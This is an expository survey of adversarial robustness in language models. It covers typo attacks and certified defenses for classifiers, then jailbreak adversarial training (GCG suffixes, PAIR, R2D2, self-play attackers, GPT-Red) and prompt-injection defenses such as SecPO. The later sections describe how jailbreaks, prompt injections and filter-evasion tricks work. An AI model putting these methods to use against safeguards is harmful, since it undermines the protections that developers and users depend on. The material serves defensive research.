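Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether training on one kind of misspelling protects against others. They trained character-based models to translate TED talks into English. They collected human misspellings from sources such as Wikipedia's edit history and replaced every word that had a known misspelling, about 40% to 50% of the test words. They also made artificial errors by scrambling the letters of each word or replacing one letter per word with a neighbor on the keyboard.

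The table shows their results for French as BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training text | Clean test | Scrambled words | Keyboard typos | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Scrambled words | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Human errors | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
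| Mix of all three | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Each model did well on the kind of error it had trained on and no better than the ordinary model on the others. Training on a mix of all three kinds worked for each of them, but it lowered the score on clean text by 5.5 points.

The results for human errors probably look better than they would in practice. Belinkov and Bisk drew the training and test errors from the same list, so a model could learn particular misspellings. In *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) call such errors "hybrid" because people made them but a program inserted them into clean text.

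Training on artificial typos may have failed to help with human errors because the typos were different from the errors people make. In a sample of about 40 German errors, Belinkov and Bisk found that 34% came from how words sound and 32% were missing letters. None of their artificial typos removed a letter.

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, added random deletions and insertions to the usual replacements and swaps. They left 60% of the words unchanged, applied each of the four kinds of typo to 10%, and drew new typos every epoch. On German text with as many human errors as their list of misspellings allowed, this training raised the translation score from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half of the points lost to the errors. The score on clean text fell by only 0.7 points.

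Deletions mattered most. When the training mix left them out, the score on human errors was 15.0, while leaving out swaps hardly changed the score. A model can therefore learn to handle human errors by training on artificial ones, provided these include the right kinds of edit.

The gain was small when errors were rare. The score rose by only 0.2 points when 2.4% of the German words were misspelled. Training on typos also made no clear difference on Reddit posts, where much of the unusual spelling is deliberate. For example, French writers shorten "catholique" to "catho", a change that random single-letter edits are unlikely to produce.

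### When an attacker chooses the typo

The errors in these translation tests were not chosen to mislead the model. Sun and colleagues measured how much BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences depends on which word is misspelled. One typo in the word with the largest loss gradient cut accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%. A typo in a random word cut it to 86.1%, and one in the word with the smallest gradient cut it to 91.7%. Even for random words, the program tried several typos and kept a harmful one, so accidental typos would presumably do less damage.

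Readers noticed the harmful typos less often. Sun and colleagues showed ten people sentences for three seconds each. With five typos per sentence, the readers noticed something wrong in 18.8% of sentences when the typos were in high-gradient words and 41.3% when they were in low-gradient words. The low-gradient words were often very common ones such as "it", whose misspellings stand out.

Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a character-level classifier on AG News to resist typos chosen to fool it. They generated the training typos with HotFlip's quick single-gradient attack, changing 20% of the characters. They then tested the classifier with HotFlip's stronger beam search, changing at most 10%.

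The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming that the attack skips texts the model already misclassifies.

| Training | Error on clean text | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% | 1.7% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% | 4.0% |
| Perturbed character embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% | 11.6% |
| HotFlip | 7.65% | 69.32% | 28.3% |

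Training on HotFlip examples helped far more than training on random typos and slightly improved accuracy on clean text. It also worked better than shifting the embeddings during training. The later benchmark found the reverse for word substitutions, where FreeLB++ beat augmentation with real attacked texts. Even after HotFlip training, the attack succeeded on more than two thirds of the texts, which Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute mainly to the stronger search used in testing. They trained and tested only on character replacements, because insertions and deletions take longer to generate, so the table doesn't show whether the model resists those.

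### Why BERT recovered so little

Pruthi and colleagues' test is less likely to overstate the defense's accuracy because of a weak search for attacks. Their program could change only the internal letters of a word, and it skipped common function words and words with fewer than four letters. For one-edit attacks, it tried every permitted edit, so the scores are true worst-case accuracies for that perturbation set. For two-edit attacks, it kept the most harmful first edit and then tried every permitted second edit. When people checked 50 attacked reviews, they judged that 48 kept their original sentiment.

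The study compared two kinds of training. One added an equal number of texts with random typos to the training data. The other repeatedly attacked the current model, added some of the texts that fooled it, and continued training until accuracy under attack stopped improving.

| Attack | Ordinary BERT | Random typos | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 90.2% | 89.6% |
| Swap two neighboring letters | 64.1% | 68.3% | 69.2% |
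| Drop a letter | 59.2% | 62.7% | 63.6% |
| Replace a letter with a keyboard neighbor | 54.3% | 57.7% | 60.1% |
| Add a letter | 46.2% | 43.6% | 50.0% |
| Any one edit | 45.8% | 41.0% | 47.0% |
| Any two edits | 24.6% | 15.8% | 20.2% |

A single character swap lowered BERT's accuracy by 26.2 points, and adversarial training recovered 5.1 points, about a fifth of that loss. Training on random typos recovered nearly as much. When the attacker could use any kind of edit, adversarial training recovered only 1.2 points, and with two edits the adversarially trained model did worse than the original.

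Pruthi and colleagues report that the trained models made few mistakes on their training examples but could not handle attacks on new words. This suggests that BERT learned individual misspellings more than a general way to read misspelled words. Learning that "beuatiful" is positive doesn't teach it what "chraming" means, because the tokenizer splits that word into different pieces.

There are also too many misspellings to learn one by one. The word "beautiful" has seven inner letters, which allow six swaps and seven deletions. If an attacker can add any of the 26 letters, there are about 200 different additions. A word-level model reads nearly all of these as the same unknown token, while BERT may read each as a different sequence. This fits the results, in which additions did the most damage and swaps the least. (Sun and colleagues found insertions the least harmful kind of typo for BERT,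 but theirs could fall at the end of a word, as in "applee".)

The training signal is also weak, because a sentiment label marks a sentence as positive but doesn't show that "beuatiful" stands for "beautiful". Pruthi and colleagues got much better results by training a separate model to recognize the intended words before the text is classified.

Ebrahimi and colleagues' larger gain doesn't necessarily mean that character-level models are easier to train. They had 120,000 news items, while Pruthi and colleagues had 8,544 reviews. A news item also usually contains several clues to its topic, whereas the sentiment of a sentence may depend on a single word. Neither experiment changed only one of these factors, so we can't tell which mattered most.

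### Typos in current language models

Large language models learn from text that already contains many misspellings, but typos still reduce their accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a typo in 10% of the words in questions from four benchmarks covering reading, common sense and mathematics. The average accuracy of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model released earlier in 2026, fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with keyboard typos and to 85.8% with swaps. Adding filler such as "um" lengthened the prompts but hardly affected the smaller open models they tested.

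Letting GPT-5.4 reason before answering did not help. With keyboard typos, its accuracy fell from 90.5% to 75.8%, a drop about five points larger than without reasoning. But Zhu and colleagues tested this model on only 100 questions per benchmark, so the difference could be due to chance.

Some of the mathematical mistakes are also not really failures of robustness. If a swap turns 48 apples into 84, no model can recover the right number. In a test with four open models, swaps made a correct answer wrong 77% of the time when they affected a number, and 33% of the time otherwise.

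The number of extra pieces a typo creates doesn't fully explain the damage. Zhu and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on mathematics problems containing either swaps or errors like those made by scanning software. The scanning errors split words into more pieces, but they lowered accuracy only from 95% to 91%, while swaps lowered it to 79%. They suggest that the scanning errors produced more familiar pieces, which is plausible but not firmly established, since each test had only 100 questions.

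Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, avoided the problem with numbers by leaving them unchanged. They tested 18 open models in up to 12 languages, using a program that imitates human typing errors. With one typo per ten words, the average scores of the instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, fell by 3.7% to 9.9% of their original values, depending on the model's family and size. Instruction tuning raised scores but did not make models more robust to typos.

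One comparison by Zhao and colleagues resembles the translation results. At seven typos per ten words, a Gemma model scored 61.9% on a reading test when the typos were realistic and 56.2% when they ignored the keyboard layout. The researchers suggest that the pretraining data contained similar human typos. If so, ordinary pretraining gives some of the benefit of training on misspelled text, again mainly for the kinds of errors in the training data.

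Larger models tended to lose less performance in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but *LANTERN* (2026) found that robustness to typos did not consistently increase with size. Even a few typos can still do a lot of harm when an attacker chooses them. In *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), one character edit cut a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 43.7% to 38.6%, and eight edits cut it to 19.2%. Typos chosen against open models also lowered the scores of larger closed models.

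These experiments tested models as their developers released them, so they don't show how much deliberate training on typos would add. Sperduti and Moreo report that few new methods for making models robust to misspellings have appeared since large language models arrived, and they think the cost of experiments is a likely reason.

### Detectors that know the attack

*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent test of training against known edits, a competition to detect machine-written text in which nine teams had access to the code for all 11 attacks. The score was the share of machine-written texts a detector caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of human-written ones.

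The average score across all the detectors, including four baselines, was 66.8% on misspelled text, close to the 69.5% on unaltered text. The hardest attack replaced letters with characters that look the same to a reader but are different inputs to the tokenizer, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". The average score on this attack was 49.2%, compared with 60.6% on paraphrased text.

That average includes detectors whose developers did nothing to prepare for the attacks. The best systems from the top two teams, Leidos and Pangram, caught 97.3% and 91.9% of the texts with look-alike characters, and about 99% of the misspelled ones. Pangram's system cleaned up the text before classifying it. Dugan and colleagues mention no such step for Leidos, which suggests that training may be enough when the attack is known in advance. However, the competition used the same altered texts for every detector.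 An adaptive attacker could search for the replacements that work best against Leidos's or Pangram's system.

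## Can misspellings be neutralized or provably bounded?

A developer can put a separate program in front of a classifier to remove misspellings, instead of training the classifier to cope with them. If this program turns many spellings into the same output, an attacker has fewer ways to influence the classifier. A developer can also prove a limit on how much a given number of edits can change the classifier's scores.

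### Recognizing the intended word

Pruthi and colleagues trained a small BiLSTM to predict the intended word at each position in a misspelled sentence. Its input for each word is the first letter, the last letter and a count of each letter in between. This omits the order of the inner letters, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" produce the same input. The network also uses the neighboring words to make each prediction.

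Training the recognizer requires no sentiment labels. A program adds random typos to film reviews, and the recognizer learns to output the original words.

The recognizer has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and outputs "unknown" for anything else. Pruthi and colleagues compared passing each unknown word on as written, sending it to a second recognizer trained on a larger collection of reviews, and replacing it with the neutral word "a". The table shows BERT's accuracy with each option when an attacker can make one or two edits of any permitted kind.

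| Unknown words | Recognition errors | Sensitivity | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recognizer | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Pass on as written | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Use second recognizer | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Replace with "a" | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Replacing unknown words with "a" gave the most robust classifier, even though it caused the most recognition errors. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by the recognizer's "sensitivity". To measure it, they run every permitted misspelling of a word through the recognizer, then divide the number of different inputs the classifier receives by the number of misspellings tried.

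For added letters, sensitivity was 19.2% when unknown words passed through unchanged and 0.8% when "a" replaced them. If a word has 200 possible additions, an attacker can choose from about 38 different inputs in the first case and one or two in the second. Accuracy stayed at 88.3% after one or two swaps of inner letters.

Substituting the neutral word for unknown words can also lower accuracy on clean text. On MRPC, the paraphrase task, it reduced BERT's clean accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0%, partly because the recognizer replaced correctly spelled names. Leaving unknown words as written did not change clean accuracy on MRPC and kept accuracy at 81.5% after two edits, though this test had only 200 examples.

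### One code for words that are easily confused

A recognizer can still choose the wrong word, and checking its output for every possible combination of typos takes too long. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) replaces the recognizer with a fixed table that gives each word a code. Words that are easy to confuse can share a code, and the classifier trains on the codes instead of the words.

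Take "at", "abet" and "about". The typo "aet" could come from "at" or "abet", and "abot" could come from "abet" or "about". If all three words share a code, none of these typos matters, but the classifier can no longer tell "at" from "about". If each word has its own code, the classifier keeps all the information, but a typo can change the code of "abet" to that of either other word. (The table gives an ambiguous typo the code of the most common word it could come from, so "at" and "about" keep their own codes.)

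Jones and colleagues call the two goals stability and fidelity. Stability means that a word's typos lead to few different codes, and fidelity means that the codes keep different words apart. Their method looks for clusters with a low value of

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_w \rho(w)\,|B(w)|\;+\;\gamma\sum_w\rho(w)\,\lVert v_w-\mu_{c(w)}\rVert^2$$

Here $\rho(w)$ is how often word $w$ occurs, $B(w)$ is the set of codes that the word and its typos can produce, and $v_w$ is the word's one-hot vector. The mean $\mu_{c(w)}$ is the frequency-weighted average of the one-hot vectors in the word's cluster. The first sum measures instability and the second measures lost information.

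Suppose "at" makes up 70% of the occurrences of these three words, "about" 29% and "abet" 1%. With $\gamma=0.3$, the value Jones and colleagues used, the costs are as follows.

| Clusters | Average number of codes | Information lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate words | 1.02 | 0 | 0.714 |
| "about" with "abet", "at" alone | 1.01 | 0.019 | 0.713 |
| All three together | 1.00 | 0.426 | 0.828 |

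Merging a rare word with a common one does little harm, but merging two common words does a lot. The program starts with 100,000 separate words and repeatedly merges the pair of clusters that most improves the total score. Each cluster's code is its most common word, so BERT can still use what it learned in pretraining.

The codes also make an exact robustness test possible. Jones and colleagues let an attacker put one typo in every word, which gives "the movie was miserable" more than 431 million versions and an average SST-2 film review about $10^{97}$. But many of these versions have the same codes. If three words in a sentence can each produce two codes and the rest only one, the sentence has eight coded versions, and the tester can run BERT on all of them. 66% of the SST-2 reviews had only one coded version. Jones and colleagues counted the few texts with more than 10,000 as failures.

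The table gives average accuracies over six GLUE tasks. "Linked clusters" merge all words connected by a chain of shared typos, while "balanced clusters" use the cost above.

| Defense | No attack | Under beam search | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | – |
| Training on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | – |
| Word recognizer | 78.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Linked clusters | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
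| Balanced clusters | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The first three defenses are probably weaker than these figures suggest, because the beam search tried only a few typos per word. Robust encodings lost very little accuracy under attack, but their clean accuracy was lower to begin with. Balanced clusters lowered it by 10.1 points on average, and by 15.5 on MNLI, where the classifier has to compare two texts. The table also doesn't account for context, which a person would use to decide whether "abot" means "about" or "abet".

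### Removing the rules on where typos can go

The attacks in both papers had to leave the first and last letters of each word intact. This restriction comes from research that found people can often read words with scrambled inner letters. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the defenses depend on such restrictions.

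Their attack, Charmer, first puts a space at each position in the text to find where a change raises the loss most. It then tries every available character at the 20 most promising positions, keeps the most harmful edit, and repeats the process up to ten times on SST-2. The table shows its success rate against BERT with each defense, first under five rules drawn from the earlier work and then with one rule removed at a time.

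| Rules | Word recognizer | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| All five rules | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| Any character allowed, not just lowercase English letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| First letters may change | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Last letters may change | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| Words under four letters may change | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| The same word may change twice | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| No rules | 100% | 100% |

A likely reason is that these edits produce strings neither defense was built to handle. A space turns "terrible" into "terr ible", and robust encodings then process the two halves as separate words. If a half is not a known word or a permitted typo of one, they replace it with a mask token. The worst-case accuracy that Jones and colleagues calculated is still correct for their perturbation set, which doesn't include inserted spaces. Covering more kinds of edits would link more words together, which would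 presumably lower clean accuracy further.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is more promising. They trained BERT on SST-2 for one epoch, using Charmer to find harmful single-character edits. The success rate of one-edit attacks fell from 64.0% to 20.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 87.2%. Accuracy under attack therefore rose from about 33% to 69%. The gain was much larger than in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment, where adversarial training barely helped against attackers who could use any kind of edit.

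The comparison with the other defenses is uneven, though, because Charmer's 100% success rate against them came from attacks with up to ten edits, while the adversarially trained model was tested only on one-edit attacks by the same method used in its training. These figures don't show how the model would do against ten edits. Training on Charmer also gave no protection against word substitutions. TextFooler succeeded on about 95% of texts both before and after the training.

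Defenders of the original rules can reply that unrestricted edits may change a word's meaning. Changing the first letter of "dull" can produce "full", and a short review may then no longer be negative. Abad Rocamora and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may change a word's meaning, but argue that this is acceptable if the sentence as a whole keeps its meaning. They measure this with a sentence encoder, and the average similarity was 0.90 for the unrestricted attacks on the word recognizer. This average is weak evidence about whether the attack preserves the meaning of the one word that may decide a review's label.

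The reply works better for changed letters than for added spaces. Most people can still read "terr ible", and people already use spaces and full stops to get past toxicity filters. A defense that fails against added spaces therefore has a practical weakness, even if some of Charmer's other successes are not real mistakes by the classifier.

### Limiting the effect of each character edit

Because interval bounds cannot cover insertions and deletions, LipsLev, from the 2025 certification paper by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, limits how much the classifier's scores can change per edit. Let $g(S)$ be the margin for text $S$, meaning the score of the predicted label minus the score of another label. If

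$$|g(S)-g(S')|\le G\cdot d(S,S')$$

for every other text $S'$, where $d$ is the edit distance, then $k$ edits can reduce the margin by at most $kG$. The number $G$ is called a Lipschitz constant.

LipsLev finds $G$ by multiplying together a limit for each layer. In the embedding layer, inserting or deleting a character changes the output by at most the length of the longest embedding, and replacing a character changes it by at most the greatest distance between two embeddings. A convolutional filter covers several neighboring characters, so each character affects several of its outputs, and the limit for this layer adds up these effects. An insertion also shifts all the later characters, but the shift doesn't change the total because the network adds up the filter outputs over the whole text.

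During training, LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's limit, which keeps $G$ at or below 1. If "sports" scores 3.1 and the next-best label scores 0.8, the margin is 2.3. Two edits can reduce the margin by at most 2, to 0.3, so one pass through the network is enough to prove that no two edits can change the label.

On AG News, the best LipsLev model had a clean accuracy of 74.80% and certified 38.80% of texts at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2. At distance 1, Abad Rocamora and colleagues also checked every altered version of each text, up to 85,686 versions. The true worst-case accuracy was 62.07%, so LipsLev failed to certify more than a third of the texts that were safe. But the full check took 29 seconds per text, compared with about 0.01 seconds for LipsLev, and was too slow to run at distance 2.

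The limit on $G$ also makes the classifier much less accurate. In a separate test on SST-2, clean accuracy fell from 87.2% without the limit to 66.6% with it, not far above the 55.7% the network would get by always giving the same answer. The network without the limit had no certified texts. Adding more layers lowered both clean and certified accuracy.

LipsLev does not cover transformers. One edit can change how a tokenizer splits a word, and standard transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

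### Deleting words at random

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) uses randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over random copies of the input and also works with transformers. It makes each copy by deleting each word with a fixed probability $p$. If an attacker inserts a word, the copies that delete it keep no trace of it. RanMASK replaces words with mask tokens instead, so an inserted word makes every copy longer.

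Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ words. The probability that a copy has lost all of them is $p^r$, so at most $1-p^r$ of the votes can change. In the worst case, all of these votes move from the leading label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by twice that share. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the two labels' shares of the vote, the prediction is safe as long as

$$\mu_1-\mu_2>2\,(1-p^r)$$

With 90% deletion and a vote of 95% to 3%, the lead is 0.92. Five replacements can reduce it by at most 0.82, but six can reduce it by 0.94, so the certified radius is 5. Huang and colleagues prove that replacements are the worst case, so the radius also covers insertions and deletions. The program estimates the vote shares from a sample and uses cautious limits in place of $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, so each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

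The deletion rate also limits the radius, so even a unanimous vote can certify at most 3 edits at a rate of 80% and 6 at 90%. On a spam dataset and a dataset of unreliable news, the median radius with 90% deletion was 6, the highest possible, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point. On AG News, raising the rate from 80% to 95% increased the median radius from 2 to 3 but lowered clean accuracy from 93.33% to 87.75%.

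The table compares the two methods on AG News. CERT-ED uses RoBERTa with 80% deletion here.

| | LipsLev | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 74.80% | 93.33% |
| Unit of edit distance | Characters | Words |
| Certified result | 38.80% of texts at distance 1, 13.93% at distance 2 | Median radius of 2 |
| Passes per text | 1 | 5,000 |
| Guarantee | Certain | 95% confidence |

The radii are in different units but can be partly converted. A typo inside a word counts as one word edit. Adding or removing a space counts as two, since it splits a word or joins two words. A radius of 2 words therefore covers any single character edit. At least half of the texts had a radius at least that large, and the model misclassified 6.67% of all texts, so at least 43% were both correct and certified against any one-character edit. That is slightly more than LipsLev's 38.80%, and the classifier is far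 more accurate, but the method takes 5,000 times as many passes through a larger network.

The LipsLev paper reports much worse results for random deletion. On the AG News model in the table, an earlier version of the method certified only 4.60% of texts at distance 1. But that test used LipsLev's own networks, which had not been trained on text with deletions, whereas Huang and colleagues train their classifiers on such text because it improves performance.

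CERT-ED also helped against DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells important words. On IMDB, it raised accuracy under attack from 30.0% to 49.9% but lowered accuracy on clean text from 94.8% to 87.9%.

As with RanMASK, a certificate can cover edits that change the correct label. Huang and colleagues point out that the sentiment of a text may depend on a single adjective, while fake news detection usually relies on features spread across the article. Certifying robustness to two word edits makes more sense for a long news article than for a one-sentence review, where deleting "not" may reverse the meaning.

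## Can large language models be trained directly on text attacks?

Adversarial training on real text works for large language models, but it needs a different loss than it does for classifiers. A film review has one correct label, so training can raise that label's probability, whereas a request for help with a crime has many acceptable refusals and far too many harmful replies to list.

The attacker also has more freedom. Someone who swaps synonyms in a review has to keep its meaning, but a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a language model produce content its developer trained it to refuse, can contain any text. The perturbation set is then practically everything the model can read. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes this kind of training as restricting a model's possible outputs, whereas training a classifier against small edits makes its output change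 less when the input changes.

Their loss has three parts:

$$L=-\log\big(1-p_\theta(t\,|\,x')\big)\;-\;\log p_\theta(r\,|\,x')\;+\;L_{\text{use}}$$

Here $x'$ is a harmful request with attack text added, $t$ is the beginning of a harmful reply, and $r$ is a fixed refusal. The first term lowers the probability of the harmful reply, and the second raises the probability of the refusal. $L_{\text{use}}$ is the ordinary training loss on normal conversations, which keeps the model useful. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that the model soon refuses everything if the training data includes no normal conversations.

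The first term has little effect once the harmful reply is unlikely. It is 2.3 when the reply has a probability of 0.9, 0.11 at 0.1 and 0.01 at 0.01. Adding $\log p_\theta(t\,|\,x')$ to the loss instead is simpler, but this term has no lower limit, and lowering the probability from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the loss as much as lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01. When Jain and colleagues combined this term with a refusal term, the model repeated "cannot" or "harm" in response to most instructions. Even when they cut harmful prompts to 5% of the training mix, it produced the same token over and over. The lack of a lower limit is a plausible reason, though they did not test it.

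### What researchers expected in 2023

In 2023, it was unclear whether text attacks were strong enough to be worth training on. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two existing attacks on the chatbot Vicuna, changing up to 30 tokens to make it produce toxic words. Guo and colleagues' search over mixtures of the vocabulary succeeded at most 1% of the time, and a newer attack, ARCA, succeeded at most 8% of the time.

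To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with a known solution. They used brute force on GPT-2, a small older model, to find short inputs that made it produce a particular unlikely output. ARCA solved 11.1% of these cases and Guo and colleagues' attack solved 3.1%. Allowing the attacks ten times as many tokens raised these figures only to 30.6% and 9.5%. HotFlip had similarly failed to find many harmful typos in film reviews.

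By contrast, when Carlini and colleagues attacked models that accept both images and text, PGD on the pixels succeeded every time. They conjectured that a better method of searching for adversarial text would also break models that accept only text.

In September 2023, Jain and colleagues reported that GCG had a 79% success rate against Vicuna. GCG uses gradients to search for a suffix of apparently meaningless tokens, which it adds to a harmful request.

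Jain and colleagues estimated that attacks like GCG needed 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images, and noted that a single attack string could take hours to generate even on several GPUs. They judged it infeasible to generate attacks during training. Instead, they took harmful prompts that people had written to test another model and made them 20% of the training mix for LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta.

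Training with the extra prompts had almost no effect on GCG, which succeeded on 96% of requests with or without them. A second version added the prompts after ordinary instruction training. Plain harmful requests then succeeded 89% of the time instead of 95%, but GCG still succeeded on 95% of requests.

Jain and colleagues concluded that the computation needed for training and for crafting attacks made large-scale adversarial training "unappealing" for language models. They left open whether better text searches or approximations that need less computation would change this.

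### Keeping the attacks between training steps

Mazeika and colleagues introduced a faster approximation, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), within five months. It also uses GCG, which took 20 minutes to produce one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model with an A100 GPU. R2D2 saves time by continuing old searches instead of starting new ones.

R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 harmful requests, each paired with attack text. At each training step, it draws eight requests from the pool, improves their attack text with five steps of GCG against the current model, and then updates the model with the three-part loss. The improved attacks go back into the pool. Every 50 training steps, R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

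R2D2 trains for 500 steps on 4,000 attacked prompts, counting repeats. At 20 minutes each, creating them all from scratch would take about 1,300 GPU-hours. The whole R2D2 run took 128 GPU-hours (16 hours on eight A100s), but with a weaker search. Allowing for resets, each attack gets only about 40 steps of GCG on average, while the version that Jain and colleagues tested used 500.

Training with these short searches still made the model much more robust to GCG. The attack succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% against the 13-billion-parameter version, the most robust of the other models tested. R2D2 also lowered the success rate of every other attack tested, but by less for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request in fluent text using the target's replies as feedback. Averaged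 over all the attacks, the two Llama 2 models were more robust than the R2D2 model.

The model trained with R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, compared with 6.5 for a similar model trained without it. Mazeika and colleagues describe this as preserving general performance, which seems generous for a drop of half a point.

In the HarmBench tests, GCG also could no longer reach a low loss on the trained model. This could mean that few harmful suffixes remain, or that training has made them harder for GCG to find, as can happen with classifiers. Carlini and colleagues' method of planting known solutions could help show which explanation is right, but the tests did not include it.

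### How long the training attacks need to be

Searching for long suffixes during training takes more time and memory than searching for short ones. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that training on short suffixes is enough to defend against long ones. By their analysis, the length of the training suffixes needs to grow only with the square root of the length of the attack suffixes.

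The proof concerns a much simpler system than a chatbot. A one-layer linear transformer reads $N$ solved examples of a regression problem, each with $d$ coordinates, and predicts the answer to a new one. The attacker adds $M$ further examples and shifts each of them within a ball. If training uses $M_{\text{train}}$ shifted examples and the later attack uses $M_{\text{test}}$, the worst-case error is at most on the order of

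$$d+\frac{d^2}{N}+N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}$$

Only the last term depends on the attack. If the attack becomes four times as long, the numerator grows 16-fold. Doubling the training length offsets this, because the denominator also grows 16-fold. The formula omits constant factors, so it can't be used to calculate how many tokens a real model needs.

Fu and colleagues therefore also trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Their loss has only two terms, one for refusal and one for usefulness, because raising the probability of a refusal already leaves less probability for harmful replies. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered the success rate of all five suffix attacks by at least 30%, even when the attack suffixes were 120 tokens long.

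For GCG, the success rate was strongly correlated with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models. This fits the theory but doesn't show that the square root is the right form, because any formula in which success rises with the length of the attack suffix and falls with the length of the training suffix might give a similar correlation. For other suffix attacks, the correlation often disappeared, in some cases because training had already reduced their success to almost zero, so it varied little.

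The saving in time is real but modest. Training Vicuna took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token ones.

Training on longer suffixes gave no further protection against PAIR, which doesn't use suffixes. PAIR's success rate against Vicuna fell from 84% to 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, but only to 55% with 50-token suffixes. With only 100 test requests, part of the gap between 42% and 55% may be chance. On Qwen2.5, the rates were 71% without adversarial training, 25% with 20-token suffixes and 26% with 50-token suffixes.

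### Training an attacker alongside the model

Many real attacks are fluent, unlike GCG suffixes, which look like gibberish. Developers can train a language model to write fluent attacks while training the target to resist them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses one model for both roles, while *MAGIC* (2026) trains a separate attacker and defender.

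Both use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. The 2025 paper treats training as a game between an attacker and a defender, and proves that if neither side can improve, the defender replies safely to anything the attacker can write. Reaching that point is the text equivalent of finding the true inner maximum, and it is also hard to verify. The guarantee also depends on a reward model, which decides which replies count as safe.

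OpenAI has used a trained attacker on its production models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) focuses on prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in data that a model processes for someone else. The attacker can edit one search result, file or similar item that the target will read. It tests versions on the target, revises them and submits one. The attacker earns a reward if a valid attack works, while the target earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. Several targets train at once so that the attacker doesn't specialize in one target's weaknesses.

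Wallace and colleagues used computation on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. They trained GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, and each main model since GPT-5.2 with earlier versions of the attacker. Large-scale adversarial training is therefore now a realistic option, at least for a company with OpenAI's resources, although in 2023 it was thought to require too much computation to be attractive. The problem is still hard, as expected. GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

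### SecPO: a loss for prompt injection

A good reply is easier to define for prompt injection. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a hidden instruction, the model should reply as if the instruction weren't there. A developer can get that reply by giving the original model the email without the instruction.

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier defense called Meta-SecAlign, which trained models on injections made from fixed templates. Against a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained this way, fixed attacks succeeded on 1.8% of test examples, but a genetic attack that could try up to 800 injections per example succeeded on 89.1%. Chen and colleagues blame both the weak training attacks and the training loss.

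Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes a good reply $y_w$ and a bad reply $y_l$ and makes the good one more likely relative to the bad one. For an injected text $x'$, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x')}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x')}-\log\frac{\pi_0(y_w|z)}{\pi_0(y_l|z)}\right]$$

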